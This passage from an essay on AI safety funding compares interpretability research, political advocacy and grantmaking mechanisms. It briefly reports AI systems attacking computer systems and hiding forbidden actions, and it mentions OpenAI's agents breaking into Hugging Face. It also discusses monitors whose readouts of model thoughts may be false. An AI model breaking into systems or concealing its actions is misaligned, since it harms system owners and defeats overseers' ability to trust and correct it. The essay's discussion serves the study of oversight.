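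Lindsey also wants to explain bad behaviour after it happens. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the situation prompted it, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a model that misunderstood its instructions needs different training from one that understood them and hid what it was doing.

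The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its products, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Their use supports both sides of the dispute about talent. Interpretability has become useful for safety, as its defenders hoped, but Anthropic's monitors don't depend on the complete explanation that the ambitious programme set out to find.

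*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the practical approach to interpretability may drive out research that improves understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers have to show that it beats easier methods that only read the model's output. Projects that succeed survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The essay also questions tools that turn internal activity into text, because they can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given explanation.

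Lindsey's account partly answers the first complaint. If models write down less of their reasoning, methods that read only the output will get worse, and methods that look inside the model will outperform them more often. The second complaint is harder to answer. A monitor that sometimes reports thoughts the model didn't have could make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe, and researchers need some independent understanding of the model to tell when this is happening. A company that uses these monitors therefore still needs some basic research, and Anthropic's team continues to study how models think and how their training generalises.

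#### Where new researchers go

What new researchers specialise in depends partly on what training programmes offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and research streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and sorted them by theme to see which kinds of researcher the field is betting on. A mentor who chooses a project in 2026 is also choosing skills that her fellows may use for years. More than 2,000 fellows are expected from such programmes this year, so mentors' choices could influence the field as much as a large grant does.

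A count of projects can't show whether too many newcomers are going into interpretability, though. The same theme can include a fellow who builds a monitor for AI agents and one who spends three months mapping a single circuit, but only the second is following the programme that Nanda thinks is probably dead. A project with five fellows also counts the same as a project with one.

Programme directors could respond to Shlegeris's criticism without turning people away from interpretability. They could ask mentors which safety decision each project would help someone make, and keep a few places for ambitious projects whose mentors cannot yet name one. Fellows who learn to test whether a monitor's reports are accurate can also use those skills in evaluation and control, so they lose less if interpretability research falls short of expectations.

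AI companies have strong reasons to pay for monitors they can use themselves, so a foundation probably adds more by paying independent researchers to check those monitors. It might also support a few attempts at the full explanation that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer put first. That work is becoming more neglected, which would normally make additional funding more valuable, but many of the people who know it best have moved on because they doubt it can succeed. A funder should therefore ask each new group what it would do differently and what result would persuade it to stop.

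## Research or political advocacy

AI companies can ignore a safety method that delays a release or raises costs, unless a law requires them to use it. In 2026 some people in the field therefore urged individual donors to fund political advocacy instead of research.

They also argued that research no longer needs these donors' money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, which trains new safety researchers, and $36.6 million to Redwood Research. By their figures, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million. They concluded that industry was winning in Washington because almost nobody was opposing it.

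### What the lobbying records show

The industry total is about right. The headline figure in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) is slightly higher. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* counts $71 million for eight of the largest companies. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

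But much of that money had little to do with AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the biggest companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and copyright. A narrower measure, Washington lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work, came to almost $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure doesn't show what the clients wanted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects including AI safety standards and export controls.

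The $310,000 is a worse guide to the other side's spending, because the CAIS Action Fund was probably not the largest group. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), which works on both present harms and catastrophic risks, reported to the US Senate that it spent $230,000 on lobbying in a single quarter. At that rate it would spend $920,000 a year, about three times as much as the CAIS Action Fund.

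Advocates of AI safety also have far more money for politics than they did in 2025. Public First Action, an advocacy group that received $20 million from Anthropic, had more than $50 million in April 2026, one of its leaders told Axios (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). It is tied to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The main industry super PAC, Leading the Future, still had $31.5 million at the end of June after giving $20 million to affiliated groups (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Industry probably still has more money, but its lead is much smaller than the 340 to 1 that the lobbying figures suggest.

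Even a correct ratio would not show that advocacy is a good buy. Safety advocacy is neglected if its budget is small, but it also faces strong opposition if industry spends heavily. Suppose each side's influence equals its share of total spending. If the safety side spends $310,000 and industry $105 million, another $1 million for safety raises its share by 0.9 percentage points. If industry spent only $10 million, the same gift would raise it by 8.6 points. Industry's $105 million is therefore a reason to expect less from each dollar given to safety advocacy, unless lawmakers respond to something other than money.

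Companies that spend heavily on lobbying sometimes get the policies they want. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* reports that eight companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress considered a long ban on state AI laws that the industry strongly supported. Congress rejected the idea twice that year, though President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December. Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying as in 2024, and the government loosened export controls on its chips. But Nvidia's executives also had direct access to the president, so its lobbying spending may not be the reason.

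### Charities and advocacy groups

American tax law makes research cheaper to support than lobbying. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. Many foundations and employers' matching schemes give only to charities, so 501(c)(4) groups depend heavily on individual donors.

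Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Since 2026, donors have been unable to deduct gifts up to the first 0.5% of their income, which for her is $25,000. The remaining $975,000 saves her at most 35% in federal tax, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs her:

$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, she could give $658,750 to a (c)(4) group. Advocacy is then the better choice only if each dollar does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research. That is a small disadvantage if advocacy is as neglected as its supporters think. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 faces no such disadvantage, because the gift does not exceed the 0.5% floor. State taxes can increase the advantage of charities, and different rules apply to gifts of shares.

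Readers of the argument soon pointed out that the legal forms don't correspond neatly to research and advocacy. The tax-deductible options in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* include PauseAI US, which organises protests, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Charities can also lobby, and those that choose a fixed limit can spend up to $1 million a year on it if their budgets are large enough, more than three times what the CAIS Action Fund spent.

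Readers also corrected the figures for Coefficient Giving. An early count, made by searching for the word "policy", found only three policy grants among the 158 that its AI fund listed for 2025. It missed grants of over $1 million each to GovAI (a policy research group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and several others. These recipients appear to be charities, so the correction doesn't show that Coefficient pays for much lobbying. But Coefficient gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in 2024. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a body related to Coefficient, filed two lobbying reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a lobbying-tracking website.

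### Paying for a halt

Michael Dickens, whose donations go to campaigns for a pause, doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough. He wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He argues that nobody knows how to write rules that would let companies build it without risking everyone's lives, so he expects only a ban to work.

MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch", meaning the systems and infrastructure they would need to shut down or ban the most advanced AI projects. It worked mainly on technical alignment for most of its history but has since turned to public outreach, and *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites this change as a reason for others to do the same. MIRI's plans for 2026 included meeting policymakers and studying how countries could carry out a global ban. PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and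 organises letters to Congress, including a campaign in May 2025 against the proposed ban on state AI laws.

Dickens doesn't expect the plan to succeed. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, sees no feasible way to lower it much, and calls a global ban the least bad of several bad plans. He also supports weaker measures that could make a ban easier later. For example, governments that monitor large collections of chips will know which ones to switch off. National rules in the United States, China and the European Union might make a treaty easier to negotiate.

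The evidence that protests would help is incomplete. Dickens reviewed the strongest studies he could find and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations work, but those studies covered nationwide protests. He found no good evidence on protests as small as PauseAI's, which by late 2025 had produced no large visible effect.

The value of a halt depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without one. If a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe in half, then raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.25 points for someone who starts from Dickens's 50%, but by only 0.025 points for someone who starts from 5%. A halt would also be worth little without safety research, because the danger returns when the halt ends if nobody has used the extra time to make AI safer.

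### Reasons to keep funding research

Legislators can usefully require a test only if someone has invented it. If a law required companies to prove that their models never deceive anyone, and no test could show this, regulators would have to ignore the law or block every release. Dickens might welcome a block on every release, but most legislators would not vote for one. Even a halt would require technical tools, because governments would have to detect secret training runs in other countries. If nobody knows how to write adequate safety rules, that is also a reason to fund research on how to write them.

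Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that the field has largely completed the abstract research it needed. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimates that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for it. He thinks the ratio should be reversed, because people already understand AI companies' bad incentives well enough and now need the political strength to change them. He estimates that fewer than 60 people work full-time as AI governance advocates in the United States, and that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

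Green-Lowe's argument is much stronger against policy papers than against technical research. Another report on why companies cut corners may add little, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell whether a powerful model is scheming. A donor who accepts his whole argument could move money from policy research to lobbying and keep funding technical research at the same level.

Advocacy can also do lasting harm. A failed research project usually wastes only its budget, while a badly run campaign can turn AI safety into one party's cause or produce a flawed law that stays in force for decades. Congress has historically repealed less than one law in full per two-year term. Campaigners can lower these risks by working with both parties and asking for laws that expire unless Congress renews them. They also point out that the parties will fight over AI whether or not safety groups take part.

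The sources of the new money could also provoke a backlash. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action for keeping most of its donors secret while listing accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. The group's only disclosed donor in April 2026 was Anthropic, so opponents can easily present the laws it supports as one company's attempt to burden its rivals.

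Another objection is that strict rules will send investment abroad. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, another part of Green-Lowe's series, expected companies to build new data centres in countries with lighter regulation. Someone else replied that to escape American law, a company would have to stop doing business in the United States, not just move its next data centre. This is a good answer for rules that apply to everyone who sells in the country, but not for a ban on training, which a company could evade by training and selling elsewhere.

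Donors can rarely check what their money bought, because most lobbying happens in private. Allegiance Strategies (2025), a public affairs firm, reported receiving $30,000 for three months' work for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity. The filing lists one lobbyist and more than twenty bills, many of them 2023 bills that had expired in January 2025, months before the period it covers. It shows what the nonprofit paid but not whether the lobbying changed any legislator's mind.

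### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It had openly campaigned for laws to reduce the risk of catastrophe, including a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings. Legis1 puts its lobbying expenses at $74,165 for the second quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would have spent roughly $300,000 a year, or about $1,500 per meeting. That money was well spent only if the meetings changed laws.

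The Center had a few concrete results. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, one of which expanded the powers of a safety office. The Center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. But a former employee who defends its record concedes that nobody knows what effect it had.

He also gives two explanations for the Center's closure. The first is that it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team early. The second is that funders set a very high standard for advocacy. He estimates that less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1–15%, and that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

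The closure is only weak evidence that funders reject advocacy altogether. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center, and Coefficient had backed the more cautious Americans for Responsible Innovation. Other funders may have disliked how bluntly the Center talked about catastrophe or thought it badly run. A donor who wants to replace it should look for a group with experienced managers and ask it to report which bills it tried to change, including those it failed to change.

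### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law passed in September 2025, is a more encouraging case for advocates. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after intense industry lobbying. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored both bills, and another group, the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored SB 53.

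Research helped too. After the veto, the governor asked a group of experts for a report on regulating advanced AI, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on it for SB 53. Leading companies had also been publishing safety plans voluntarily since 2023, so the law could require something they already knew how to do. Advocates got the law passed, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe, because no existing test could show that.

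California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have become models for other states, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. A law passed in one large state can therefore matter beyond its direct effect on companies there. Dickens considers both laws a step in the right direction but "far too weak to prevent extinction".

Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, and Anthropic employees gave more to them than to any other candidates. American law limits how much each person can give directly to a candidate, so one billionaire can't replace a hundred small donors. By contrast, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June, or about $1.1 million per candidate. Someone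 giving a few thousand dollars would hardly affect those totals, but she can give money to a candidate, which foundations are not allowed to do.

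## How priorities become grants

Few donors have time to compare hundreds of research and advocacy groups, so most of the money passes through grantmakers, the people who find projects, assess them and recommend them to a funder. Funders can choose only among the projects they see, so grantmakers have a lot of influence over what the field does.

### From an idea to a payment

In an open call, the applicant takes the first step. For its call on middle powers, Astralis Foundation said the first form should take less than an hour, and promised a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. A grantmaker reads each proposal, investigates the team and writes a recommendation for someone more senior. Drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell (2026) explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the answer is often more than a yes or no.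 The grantmaker may ask a team to expand one part of its plan and shrink another, or hold back half the money until the team reaches a milestone.

When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder already knows the group's record. Coefficient encourages its strongest groups to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal, for example, is more than double what the group received in the previous four years.

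Sometimes nobody applies for a grant because the right organisation doesn't exist. The grantmaker then outlines a project, looks for a founder and helps them start it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, wants to create a credible scorecard for AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements, and more outside auditors. Developing projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient paused an open call on AI governance partly to free up staff time for it.

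Coefficient expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate that Asterisk magazine hosted in July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, compares this to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. One success is the training programme MATS, which was a student side project when it got its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts of about 100 each year. But if each grant has a 1% chance of succeeding like that, a grantmaker who makes 100 grants has a 37% chance of no such success. Her results therefore reveal little about her judgement for years, so her employer has to rely on the quality of her reasoning.

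### Coefficient Giving's faster process

Charities typically wait more than six months for an answer to a grant application, according to Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform meant to be quicker. Coefficient Giving has tried to cut its own delays. Its investigations are shorter, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved one grant of $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The money will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

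Fewer approvals mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. If each reviewer independently spots half of the bad proposals, two reviewers let through a quarter of them, and four let through about 6%. But reviewers who work together make similar mistakes, so the extra two would catch fewer bad proposals than independent reviewers would.

Coefficient can limit its losses by paying in stages. Tsimerman's $10 million is an initial grant, and about a third of Resolution's $160 million is conditional. This protects the money only if Coefficient is willing to stop funding a project that disappoints, which is much harder once a group has hired 60 people.

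Resolution's grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One large grant takes much less staff time than 100 small ones, so making large grants is an easy way to spend faster. But it favours groups that already know how to use a large sum, and a funder who made only large grants would never have found MATS in 2019.

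Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks people to found new organisations through a public call, talent scouts, bounties for successful referrals, and pitch days and workshops with partners. Coefficient points out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had almost nothing similar until recently. It thinks many suitable founders now work at frontier AI companies. They know the systems well, but some will own shares in the companies their new organisations ought to scrutinise, so Coefficient should ask about those holdings before it pays the founders.

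### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. His figure rises to 70 to 90 if he includes managers, advisers and people in related roles. If the narrower group directs the $1.85 billion that the thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's table expect to give this year, each person is responsible for an average of $31–62 million. The average for the wider group is $21–26 million.

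The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team is some evidence that a shortage of staff has limited grantmaking. The team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding every good project, the extra grants should have done less good per dollar.

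But the staff were judging their own grants, and a stronger wish to spend on AI could have caused both the hiring and the giving. Coefficient's commitments across technical safety, security and field-building are also on course to nearly triple again in 2026, partly because it is making larger grants and requiring fewer approvals, so its procedures had evidently been limiting its grantmaking too.

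Good projects may be scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

#### Scott Alexander's objection

In May 2026 Muehlhauser appealed for applicants, warning that each grantmaker Coefficient failed to hire would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that either these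 evaluators do the job well, in which case Coefficient should be able to do the same, or the job is too hard for them and the fund may be doing harm.

Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five. Muehlhauser did not discuss individual groups, but he gave several reasons why a good one might still need money:

- It may want other funders, whose money is harder to find than Coefficient's.
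- It could do some good with the extra money, but less than Coefficient requires of a grant.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every group every few months.
- It may be waiting for a grantmaker to review it.

He added that his new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications.

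Muehlhauser's reply gives reasons for the funding gaps, but only the last two concern a shortage of grantmakers, and both have a cheaper remedy than hiring. Coefficient could let trusted groups draw a limited extra sum without a new investigation. A group that wants independence needs other donors, however many people Coefficient employs. The shortage is a more convincing explanation for gaps in funding new organisations, since somebody has to notice that one is needed, find a founder and stay in touch with her.

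The amount of money a grantmaker moves also overstates the value of hiring her. If she spends $30 million that would otherwise wait a year, and the delay would reduce its value by a fifth, hiring her is worth about $6 million to the field. That is still a lot for one hire, and the figure is higher if delay loses more value or if she creates a group that nobody else would have started.

Some of the shortage may come from how funders hire. Muehlhauser says generalists can start straight after university, but a reader pointed out that the people he named as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford. Alexander complained that organisations appeal for help and then turn away thousands of capable applicants. Muehlhauser answers that a team can take on only as many beginners as its experienced managers can supervise.

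### One funder's influence on the field

In January 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came through Coefficient from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many organisations got around 80% of their budgets from it.

Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can feel, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States were also going without funding because they were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence. Any of these decisions may have been right, but a group that loses 80% of its income must quickly find a new funder or dismiss most of its staff, and in a field with one dominant funder there may be nobody else to ask.

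*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* predicted that new donors would probably cover the most urgent gaps within a couple of years. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of what the thirteen grantmakers gave in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The 2026 figure relies on a guess that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety this year. Without that sum, Coefficient's share is about 63%. Todd may have counted different funders, so comparing his figure with Manifund's can't show whether concentration has changed since early 2025.

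Coefficient influences more than its own grants because it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. In an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre for research on philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz always meant Coefficient's research to serve other donors too. Sharing it saves each donor from repeating the work, but if Coefficient misjudges a subject, the mistake can affect all of these donors' grants.

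Coefficient wants more funders who think independently. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar on AI safety, because they are in areas Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund. A donor who accepts that estimate should give to those opportunities before adding to a group Coefficient already supports generously.

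### Several evaluators instead of one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators to judge the same applications separately. The process works in these steps:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for a project at every level of funding.
2. A computer simulation lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes wherever it would do most good by her own estimates, allowing for what others have already given.
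3. The evaluators vote on which disagreements to discuss, meet, and revise their estimates until the end of the last meeting.
4. The donors decide how far to trust each evaluator. In at least one round they could also adjust the final amounts.

A project can get money if one evaluator strongly believes in it, even if the others don't. A committee that needed broad agreement would probably reject such a project. Funding under this method was still concentrated in AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations recommended that year by cause and found that AI received about 86% of roughly $34 million.

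Applicants who can't wait for a full round may get an early "speculation grant". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that in 2025 these grants exceeded what the evaluators later recommended by $0.59 million. That is less than 2% of the year's total, which is a small cost for funding applicants sooner.

#### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka and his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, helped develop the software behind that process. In 2026 they opened a similar platform to other donors. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a funding round every three months. Evaluators make a ranked list of the projects they would support and state how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Donors can make their own list or assign money to evaluators they trust.

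When several donors choose the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, paying $75,000 and $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000. This reduces the incentive to wait for somebody else to pay.

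Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Habryka thinks a donor who brings her own evaluator could finish in two or three hours, while one who chooses projects herself should allow about 50 hours. Once donors confirm their final amounts, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently excludes anyone who doesn't. For urgent projects, a donor can give someone she trusts a budget to spend immediately. If a project funded this way wins support in the next round, the new money first refills the budget.

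The platform charges donors 3% and pays evaluators another 2% of the money they direct, with lower rates for very large donors. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. The fee pays for work that many people would otherwise do without pay, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what donors already like.

Nobody on the platform can veto another person's grant. This helps unpopular projects, but it also makes the unilateralist's curse more likely, since one mistaken donor is enough to fund a harmful project. Sharing evaluations partly guards against this, because donors can read criticism of a project before funding it.

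In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the platform a strong version of something the field urgently needs. He has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and signed up for the platform's first round, so he knows the method well but also had a stake in the platform's success.

Applications for the first round closed on 22 August, and the platform has since settled the grants. Habryka had expected donors to give $15–25 million. Four rounds of that size a year would direct $60–100 million, or 3–5% of what the thirteen grantmakers expect to give in 2026. Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to the first round, already supply much of the field's money, so the platform adds new judges more than new money. This still makes funding decisions less concentrated, because a group that Coefficient's staff reject can now persuade someone else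 to fund it with Moskovitz's money.

#### Faster grants and prizes

Manifund gives individual "regrantors" a budget and lets each choose grants alone, sometimes within days. This suits a researcher who needs a small sum quickly, but one person's enthusiasm or friendship can determine who gets funded.

A prize goes to whoever meets its goal, so grantmakers don't choose the recipient. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million between them. A funder could pay anyone who reproduced an important safety result or built a working test. But prizes need a goal that judges can check, and much alignment research has no such goal. They also pay only after the work is done, so they don't help a capable researcher who can't afford to start.

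### Money from AI company shares

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) notes that Redwood was relying on Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune. Groups like Redwood investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and may soon depend on donors whose wealth comes from those companies.

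A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money if her grantee publishes a damaging report. She can remove that conflict by selling the shares, but she will probably keep the beliefs she formed at the company. One critic of the large donations expected from Anthropic money fears that the donors will assume that alignment is solvable, that solving it requires building more advanced models, and that technical research does more good than campaigning against AI companies. Groups that want to stop those companies would then get little, even if every donor were honest.

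There is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this. Anthropic employees donated to the campaigns of the legislators who wrote California's and New York's AI safety laws, both of which impose duties on Anthropic. But neither law stops a company from building more powerful models, so the donations don't show that the same employees would fund a campaign to halt development.

Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. He acknowledges that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation work on many of the same issues. The two organisations compare notes, and the OpenAI Foundation hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease. Because there are so few experienced grantmakers, funders with different sources of money may still think alike.

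The OpenAI Foundation lets the local nonprofits in its $50 million programme use any company's AI tools or none. This prevents the crudest conflict of interest, in which a grant buys customers for OpenAI. But it is weak evidence that the foundation is independent of the company, because those nonprofits provide community services, arts and journalism. An unrestricted, multi-year grant to a group that investigates OpenAI would be much stronger evidence.

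Companies and shareholders can also pay into a fund and let somebody else choose the grants. OpenAI contributes to Britain's Alignment Project, but the AI Security Institute runs it and announced its first 60 grants together. OpenAI could still decline to contribute again, so it is safest to have a large sum paid in advance. Donors outside the AI industry can support work that shareholders are likely to neglect. Humanity AI, a pooled fund concerned with AI's effects on society, announced just over $18 million in May, including $10 million for an open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). That is only about 1% of what the thirteen AI safety grantmakers expect to give this year.

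### Private fortunes and public priorities

Even donors with no conflict of interest use private wealth to influence matters that affect everyone. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in the Asterisk debate that this is an exercise of power and deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. He imagines Bill Gates liking a foreign school curriculum he sees in a documentary and launching a trial of it in America, whereas Reich can't put his own ideas about schools into practice.

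Someone who gives $100 to charity doesn't have to justify her choice to the public, and Berger thinks a free society should allow richer donors much of the same freedom. He also argues that democracies neglect those who can't vote in them. For example, children who need a malaria vaccine have no representative in Congress, and farm animals have none in any legislature.

Reich accepts that donors want to express their values but asks why taxpayers should subsidise it. Berger agrees that the subsidy favours the rich, because deductions are worth more to people in higher tax brackets and donors of shares can avoid capital gains tax. This is a good reason to change the tax rules, but it doesn't show what a donor should do with her money under the current rules.

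Berger's argument about people without votes is less persuasive for AI safety than for malaria. Future generations and people in poorer countries can't vote in American elections, but American voters also face the risks of AI and could decide how much caution they want. Still, they never voted to build AI systems. If foundations withdrew, AI companies would have even more influence over how society prepares for the technology.

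Reich would let philanthropists pay for long experiments that companies and elected governments won't fund, then ask the public to adopt the ones that work. By that standard, a foundation could reasonably fund a new test for dangerous AI abilities and offer it to regulators. A permanent private body that decided which models were safe would be harder to justify. Reich also warns that the danger of rule by the rich grows as donors try to change public policy, although he accepts work that strengthens public institutions and seeks a legislature's approval. Funders should be especially open about AI governance grants because these come closest to that danger.

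He has found that rich donors want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to employ few people, and he thinks they can usually manage only two of the three. He therefore recommends that they give through organisations such as Coefficient. He also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but never require them to pass the money on. On average these accounts pay out 15–20% a year, but more than a third make no grants in a given year.

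Giving through Coefficient gets money to projects sooner, but it leaves more decisions to the field's dominant funder. Asterisk, which hosted the debate, receives money from Coefficient, and Reich once sat on the board of GiveWell, where Coefficient began. Donors who share his concern about private power could split their money among several independent evaluators and publish the reasons for each grant.
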